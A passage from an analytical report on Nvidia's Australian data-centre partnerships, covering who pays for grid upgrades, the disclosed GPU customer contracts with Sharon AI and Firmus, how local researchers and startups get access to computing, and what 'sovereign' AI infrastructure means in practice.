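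Data centers already pay for equipment that serves only their site, but who should pay for upgrades deeper in the network is disputed. Bowen (2026) has asked the AEMC for two rule changes that would make data centers pay for the upgrades their connections trigger. The current rules stand until the AEMC acts on the requests. *Hefty network fees discussed as state government reveals massive scale* (Hannam, 2026) reports that New South Wales officials have discussed large network fees for projects that would be the biggest single loads in the state.

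A data center can open before a new wind farm does, so the AEMC described options that would let data centers use existing renewable supply at first and surrender extra certificates in later years. Williamson (2026), in *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later*, reports that this approach could add A$40 billion to power bills, the largest published estimate of the cost.

The mechanism is sound, since certificates surrendered in 2032 do not lower prices in 2028. The A$40 billion is hard to translate into a household bill. It is about A$1,700 for each of the 23 million people on the eastern grid, but businesses pay a large part of electricity bills, and the yearly effect depends on how long the catch-up takes. The figure is also a projection, and data centers still use only 3% of the grid's electricity, so their effect on household bills so far is probably small.

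### The public dispute

AEMC chair Anna Collyer supports the investment but told an industry conference that "we can't pursue that opportunity at the expense of energy customers", according to w.media's *AEMC advances data centre grid rules*. Her agency's proposals would let data centers keep growing if they bring their own electricity supply. AEMO's requests concern grid stability more than prices.

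In its *Submission to the AEMC Draft Determination* (2026), the lobby group Data Centres Australia presents the sector as part of a global race for investment. The industry's best argument on electricity is that governments shouldn't plan for the full 67 GW because data centers draw far less than they request, and AEMO assumes the same in its forecast. This is a persuasive reason to plan for a lower total, but it also supports charging companies for capacity they reserve and don't use.

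Some businesses have accepted strict conditions. In February 2026, industry, union, community and environment groups jointly proposed eight principles to the federal government. The Electrical Trades Union's *Data centre rush must power itself say industry, unions and environment groups* (2026) says data centers should install their own renewable energy, train new tradespeople and use water responsibly. These groups want conditions on growth, while the Australian Greens' *PM’s data centre backflip is a climate and energy disaster* (2026) calls for a moratorium until the new standards are ready.

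Critics also doubt that the final standards will be strict. A federal consultation paper in September raised questions about the government's commitment to renewables, and the headline of Hannam's *Massive loophole* (2026) quotes one reaction to it. The day before, according to Hannam's *Bowen test* (2026), analysts had warned that one proposed data center, costing more than A$30 billion, could use up to a fifth of a state's electricity unless it was required to supply its own renewable power. A weak rule for a site that large could raise emissions across the state.

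People who live near the sites have more immediate complaints, such as noise, diesel fumes and construction in their streets, which national energy standards would not resolve. Opposition in Melbourne has already led NEXTDC to plan for sites farther from homes. In Tasmania, planning rules let Latrobe Council approve Firmus's research facility without a vote or public advertising. Faster assessment in New South Wales could cause the same resentment if residents hear about a project only after the important decisions have been made. Opposition from residents of a few streets can delay a power line for Nvidia's partners longer than any federal standard now in force.

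## Who will use the computing and what "sovereign" means

Most of the GPUs that the partners have promised to customers in Australia will go to foreign technology companies or to buyers that Sharon AI still has to find. In its September release, Nvidia mainly described the users as Australian startups, universities, researchers and enterprises, but it also referred to "Surging Demand From AI Labs" in the subtitle and wrote that the new capacity would support "regional and global demand".

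### The customers who have signed

Among the AI cloud companies, Sharon AI and Firmus have disclosed contracts for GPUs in Australia and New Zealand:

| Customer | Seller | Hardware | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, for resale to others | Sharon AI | Up to 40,000 GB300s | US$4.88 billion over six years |
| Unnamed AI lab | Sharon AI | Probably 14 MW, in New Zealand | US$1.32 billion over five years |
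| ESDS, an Indian cloud company | Sharon AI | About 8,200 B300s | US$1.25 billion over five years |
| Unnamed technology company | Sharon AI | Probably 5,000 to 6,000 GPUs | US$950 million over five years |
| Unnamed AI platform | Sharon AI | 2,048 B300s at first | US$373 million over five years |
| Canva and GMI Cloud | Sharon AI | Not disclosed | About US$50 million together |
| Unnamed technology firm, probably Meta | Firmus | About 18,400 GB300s | "Multi-billion" |

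Canva, which makes design software, is the only Australian company on the list. Sharon AI (2026) told analysts in August that its contracts with Canva, GMI Cloud and ESDS were worth US$1.3 billion in total. Subtracting ESDS's US$1.25 billion leaves the US$50 million for Canva and GMI Cloud. Allowing for rounding, the two could be paying up to US$100 million, which is still about 1% of the US$8.8 billion that Sharon AI had under contract. GMI Cloud is itself an AI cloud company and may rent its share to someone else.

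ESDS is the largest customer Sharon AI has named, apart from Nvidia. The GPUs for ESDS go into a NEXTDC data center, and Sharon AI had to deliver them by 16 September 2026, according to Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal, Canva customer reveal* (2026). ESDS has to back the contract with US$140 million in bank guarantees or letters of credit, enough to cover almost seven months of payments. ESDS probably wasn't paying in full by the end of September, since Sean puts Sharon AI's revenue at that point at US$50 million a year, a fifth of what ESDS alone will owe annually once it has tested and accepted its cluster.

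Firmus's customer is almost certainly Meta, the owner of Facebook. Bloomberg reported the contract in March without naming the customer, but *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026) says that Firmus's 42 MW in CDC's Melbourne data center serves Meta. The 18,400 GPUs would need about that much power, and Firmus has no other large site running in Australia. OpenAI is also a client of Firmus, but its contract is for sites in Malaysia.

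Firmus had practically no business in Australia before the Melbourne site opened. It booked US$1,327 of Australian revenue in the year to June 2026, Sean writes, citing the national broadcaster ABC.

### How much is left for Australian users

Excluding Nvidia and the New Zealand contract, the customers in the table are taking about 34,000 GPUs in Australia. Canva and GMI Cloud probably account for a few hundred of these, or perhaps a thousand if their contracts are short. The identifiable local share is therefore 1% to 3%, and even that assumes GMI Cloud's part is local.

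We can't properly estimate what share of the roughly 74,000 GPUs Australian users will get, because Sharon AI has not published a list of buyers for the 40,000 it is reselling, which Nvidia has guaranteed. The share would be about 1% if all 40,000 go abroad and about 55% if they all go to Australian companies.

The low end is much more likely, and a local share of less than 10% is a reasonable guess. Sharon AI's chief executive, James Manning, told analysts that "our customers are global". He expects to sell the Nvidia-backed GPUs mainly to "AI natives", companies built around AI, on contracts of three to five years. He gave the example of a customer that wants 5,000 GPUs now and another 5,000 later. At US$4.16 per GPU per hour, the price in Sharon AI's contract with the AI platform, 5,000 GPUs cost US$182 million a year. Canva or Atlassian could afford that, but very few other Australian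 software companies could.

By November, customers had contracted 129 MW of Sharon AI's 212 MW, leaving 83 MW unsold. Manning said that the 80 MW the company added in August is all in Australia, so the New Zealand contract must use part of the earlier 132 MW. Australian organizations can bid for the unsold capacity in competition with other buyers.

The site owners' contracts support the same conclusion. CDC's unnamed American customer has signed for 555 MW, which is about half of CDC's contracted capacity and several times the power that all the GPUs in the table need.

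Foreign buyers may still serve Australian users. ESDS can rent its GPUs to an Australian hospital, and Meta could use computing capacity in Melbourne to run AI features for Australians on Facebook and Instagram. But those companies will decide who gets the computing and how much to charge for it.

### Heidi, Atlassian and ProCan

Nvidia's release mentions three local users. Two of them, Heidi and Atlassian, work with Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. "Open" means that anyone can download the finished model, change it and run it on their own hardware. Users of a closed model such as GPT have to send each request to the developer's service because they can't download a copy.

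Heidi's software listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinician's notes. The company continues training Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the family, on clinical material, a step called post-training. Yu Liu, Heidi's chief technology officer, says the adapted model helps the software reason across patient histories, clinical context and medical guidelines. An open model suits this work because Heidi can keep both patients' records and the adapted model on machines it chooses.

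Atlassian uses Nvidia's technology to improve semantic search in Rovo, the AI assistant in its workplace software. Semantic search finds documents by meaning rather than by matching words. A model turns each document and the user's question into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the search returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. An employee who types "time off after a baby" can find a page titled "Parental leave policy". Atlassian also uses Nvidia hardware for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

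Neither company needs a site the size of Bundey for this. Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 Ultra with about 500 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Stored at four bits each, they take about 250 gigabytes, which fits easily in the memory of a single server with eight modern GPUs. Heidi would need more servers to handle thousands of appointments at once, and still more for post-training, but the total would probably be hundreds of GPUs rather than tens of thousands.

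The ProCan cancer team measures thousands of proteins in tumor samples and looks for patterns that predict which treatment will work. ProCan is the best local example in the release because it is the only one Nvidia connects to a partner's service, ResetData's. Atlassian's Guihong Cao says only that Australia's infrastructure "will play an increasingly important role", and Liu does not say where Heidi's models run.

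### How a university or startup gets access

Nvidia's September announcement included no reserved capacity, discount or application process for universities, researchers or startups. None of the contracts that Sharon AI and Firmus have disclosed reserves capacity for them either. Local users therefore have to buy computing like any other customer.

Manning described how one of Sharon AI's standard contracts works:

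1. The customer signs and pays part of the price in advance, and Sharon AI uses the money to order the hardware.
2. The hardware arrives within three to four months. Installation takes another two to four weeks.
3. From about the fifth month, the customer pays every month on take-or-pay terms until the contract ends.

This suits an AI lab with steady work but is a poor fit for a professor with a three-year grant or a startup that may change its product next year. Renting a single rack of 72 GPUs at US$4.16 per GPU per hour costs US$2.6 million a year, or US$13 million over five years. ESDS pays less, US$3.48 per GPU per hour, probably because it took four times as many GPUs as the AI platform.

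Smaller users can rent for shorter periods. At international prices from this autumn, eight H100s cost about US$16,000 a month (US$2.74 per GPU-hour) and eight B200s about US$39,000 (US$6.75 per GPU-hour). Australian prices may differ. Besides ResetData and Latitude.sh, Sharon AI has one cluster suited to orders of this size. Cisco (2026) announced the cluster in February, with 1,024 GPUs, or 1.5% of the 68,000 that Sharon AI plans. It is aimed at businesses that want all their processing done in Australia.

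Researchers at universities and public institutes can get free computing time at Australia's two national supercomputing centers, the National Computational Infrastructure in Canberra and Pawsey in Perth. They apply once a year to a national scheme, and experts rank the proposals. Successful applicants may get less time than they asked for, and a researcher who has an idea just after the deadline can wait a year. The scheme does not serve ordinary startups.

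The public machines are also small by AI standards. Canberra's Gadi entered service with 640 Nvidia V100s, which new versions of CUDA no longer support. The center has since added some newer GPUs. Pawsey's Setonix has about 770 AMD GPUs, so software written for Nvidia needs adapting. Firmus's Melbourne site has thirteen times as many GPUs as those two original installations combined, and each of its GPUs is far more powerful.

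Monash University in Melbourne instead bought its own machine, MAVERIC, which it developed with Dell, Nvidia and CDC. It uses Nvidia's GB200 racks, one generation behind GB300. *Dell bolsters Australia’s sovereign AI ambitions with high-performance computing infrastructure*, from the government's trade agency, Austrade, lists drug discovery, genomics, autonomous systems and materials science among MAVERIC's uses. Researchers can train language models there and keep sensitive data on the university's own system. Austrade does not give the number of racks or a price for outside users.

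MAVERIC does more for Monash's researchers than Nvidia's 2 GW target does, even if it is a thousandth of the size. The university decides who uses it, and research teams do not have to outbid AI labs for time. But Monash has to pay for the whole machine and will own aging GPUs in five years. A state or federal government could get a similar result without building anything by buying a block of GPU time from one of the partners and allocating it on merit. At Sharon AI's recent price, 500 GPUs would cost about US$18 million a year and add considerably to what researchers have now.

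### Five tests of "sovereign"

The partners use "sovereign" loosely. *Sharon AI signs USD $373 million cloud deal in Australia* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Manning used it about the contract with the AI platform, whose owner he described only as global. Tech Edition's *Firmus Technologies Group selects VAST AI Operating System* uses it for Firmus's sites across Asia-Pacific, whose best-known clients are Meta and OpenAI. The term can refer to at least five different kinds of control. Sharon AI and CDC are useful for comparing them, because Sharon AI owns computers and has an American parent, while CDC owns buildings and has mostly public investors from the region.

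| Kind of control | Sharon AI | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Australia or New Zealand | Australia or New Zealand |
| Who owns the operator | A holding company listed in New York | A New Zealand investor (49.7%) and Australian public funds (46.5%) |
| Whose law reaches the data | Australian and American | Australian, plus the law of the tenant's home country |
| Who controls the chip supply | Nvidia and the US government | The same, for tenants that use Nvidia |
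| Who controls the models | Each customer | Each tenant or its customers |

**Data residency**, or where the data is stored, is the easiest promise to keep, and both companies can keep it. It matters most to hospitals, banks and government agencies. Australia's general privacy law usually allows a company to send personal data abroad but leaves it responsible if the recipient misuses the data, so hosting in Australia removes a legal risk. Customers still have to check that the contract covers backups, logs and support staff in other countries. Hosting in Australia also keeps data at home only for Australian customers. If ESDS rents its Australian GPUs to customers in India, their data leaves India.

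**Who owns the operator** is less clear than the companies' descriptions suggest. Manning says Sharon AI has its headquarters in Australia, but Sean notes that its filings give an American head office address. The parent company is SharonAI Holdings Inc., and American investors led its stock market listing. CDC has a stronger claim to being Australian, although its largest shareholder is from New Zealand. The federal government has its own rating system for the data centers that hold its data. To earn the highest rating, as CDC did in 2021, a company must let the government set conditions on its ownership and control.

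**Which country's laws apply to the data** depends much more on the company that holds it than on where the building is. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, an American court can order a cloud company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the computers are abroad. This very likely covers Sharon AI through its parent. American intelligence agencies have separate powers. Since January 2024, an agreement between the US and Australia has also let police in each country send some orders for data in serious criminal investigations directly to companies in the other.

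A customer can partly protect its data by encrypting its files and keeping the keys, because an operator can't hand over what it can't read. This works well for storage but is harder during computing, because the GPU normally has to work on decrypted data. Recent Nvidia GPUs can keep the data encrypted in transit and shield it from the operator.

CDC is in a different position because a colocation owner does not normally have access to the data on its tenants' computers, so an American order to CDC would produce little. But the same investigators could go to the tenant, and CDC's largest tenant is American. The owner's nationality can matter little, as at the Melbourne site, where CDC owns the building, Firmus rents out the GPUs, and the user is probably Meta, which has to obey American courts wherever it keeps its data.

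Hosting the machines in Australia puts them within reach of Australian courts and police. Australia's critical infrastructure law also lets the government intervene at a data center in the country during a serious cyberattack, a power it does not have over a data center in Virginia.

Neither company can pass the test of **who controls the chip supply**, because the US Commerce Department decides which countries can buy advanced AI chips. Its rules apply to Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company makes most of them. The rules still apply after delivery, so Sharon AI could not resell its GB300s to a Chinese company without American permission.

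So far the US has treated Australia well on chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip sales to most countries but exempted 18 close partners, including Australia. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it. That August, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. He did not name Australia, but the threat was relevant because Australia regulates those companies more actively than most countries do.

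If the US restricted exports, GPUs already in Australia would keep working, but operators would lose access to new GPU generations, spare parts and possibly software updates, and the damage would grow over several years. Sharon AI would find it much harder to adapt than CDC, partly because it also relies on two other American companies, VAST Data for storage and Rafay for the software that manages its GPUs. In *Sharon AI signs five-year Rafay deal for GPU orchestration*, Mitchell (2026) describes Rafay's product as the central layer for Sharon AI's operations, with room for up to 150,000 GPUs.

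Local users can gain the most independence through **control of the models**. Once Heidi has downloaded Nemotron, Nvidia can't switch the model off remotely, and Heidi can move it to another data center. Nvidia still chose the original training data and decides whether to release a successor. A company that relies on a closed American model has less control, even if the model runs in Melbourne, because the developer can change it, raise the price or end the service.

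### The dispute over the word

Critics argue that the partners are marketing local hosting as independence. TNW's *Nvidia signs eight Australian data centre partners for up to 2GW* points out that the GPUs, the network between them, the software and the building design are all American, even if the racks are in Australia. It says hosting the data locally is better than sending it to Virginia, but "it is not independence". TNW also thinks the distinction has become more important as the US pressures Australia over its rules for online platforms.

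This is right, but almost no country could meet the standard it sets. European countries that are building public AI data centers also buy most of their chips from Nvidia. A fairer complaint is that the word "sovereign" hides differences between the partners. AirTrunk, for example, belongs to American and Canadian investors, while a government agency that rents space from CDC and runs an open model on its own computers there has a lot of control over everything except the chips.

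The partners reply that local capacity has practical benefits even if the hardware is foreign. Manning says Australia's advantages become useful only when organizations can get computing "without compromising on security or sovereignty". The argument is strongest for data residency, which a bank or hospital may need before it can use AI. But few of the disclosed customers seem to have come to Australia for that reason. A global AI lab that rents thousands of GPUs in the region is more likely to want power and chips it can't get soon enough elsewhere.

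Faster responses are a smaller benefit. Light in a fiber cable takes about 0.12 seconds to travel from Sydney to California and back. That delay can be annoying in a live voice conversation, but a clinician who waits several seconds for a written summary won't notice it. Megaport's service is most useful for applications that send many short requests in a row, because the delays add up.

AirTrunk's Damien Spillane says the industry is also creating "skilled expertise". Building and running liquid-cooled halls does teach useful skills, and Australian engineers at Firmus designed their own cooling system. Sharon AI is a weaker example because it has given procurement, testing and installation across Asia-Pacific to the American company World Wide Technology. Manning told analysts that such partnerships mean Sharon AI's own technical staff doesn't have to grow as fast. That is sensible for a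 young company trying to move quickly, but much of the experience of assembling large GPU clusters will stay with the contractor.

Local users might also get computing sooner because more of it will be nearby. For now, though, they have no priority over foreign customers, and GPUs are scarce enough that Sharon AI can raise its prices with each new contract. Local users should find it easier to get computing if the shortage eases, or when the five-year contracts end from 2031 onward and thousands of GPUs come back on the market. Those GPUs will be several generations old, but they would still be much better than the machines most Australian researchers use now.
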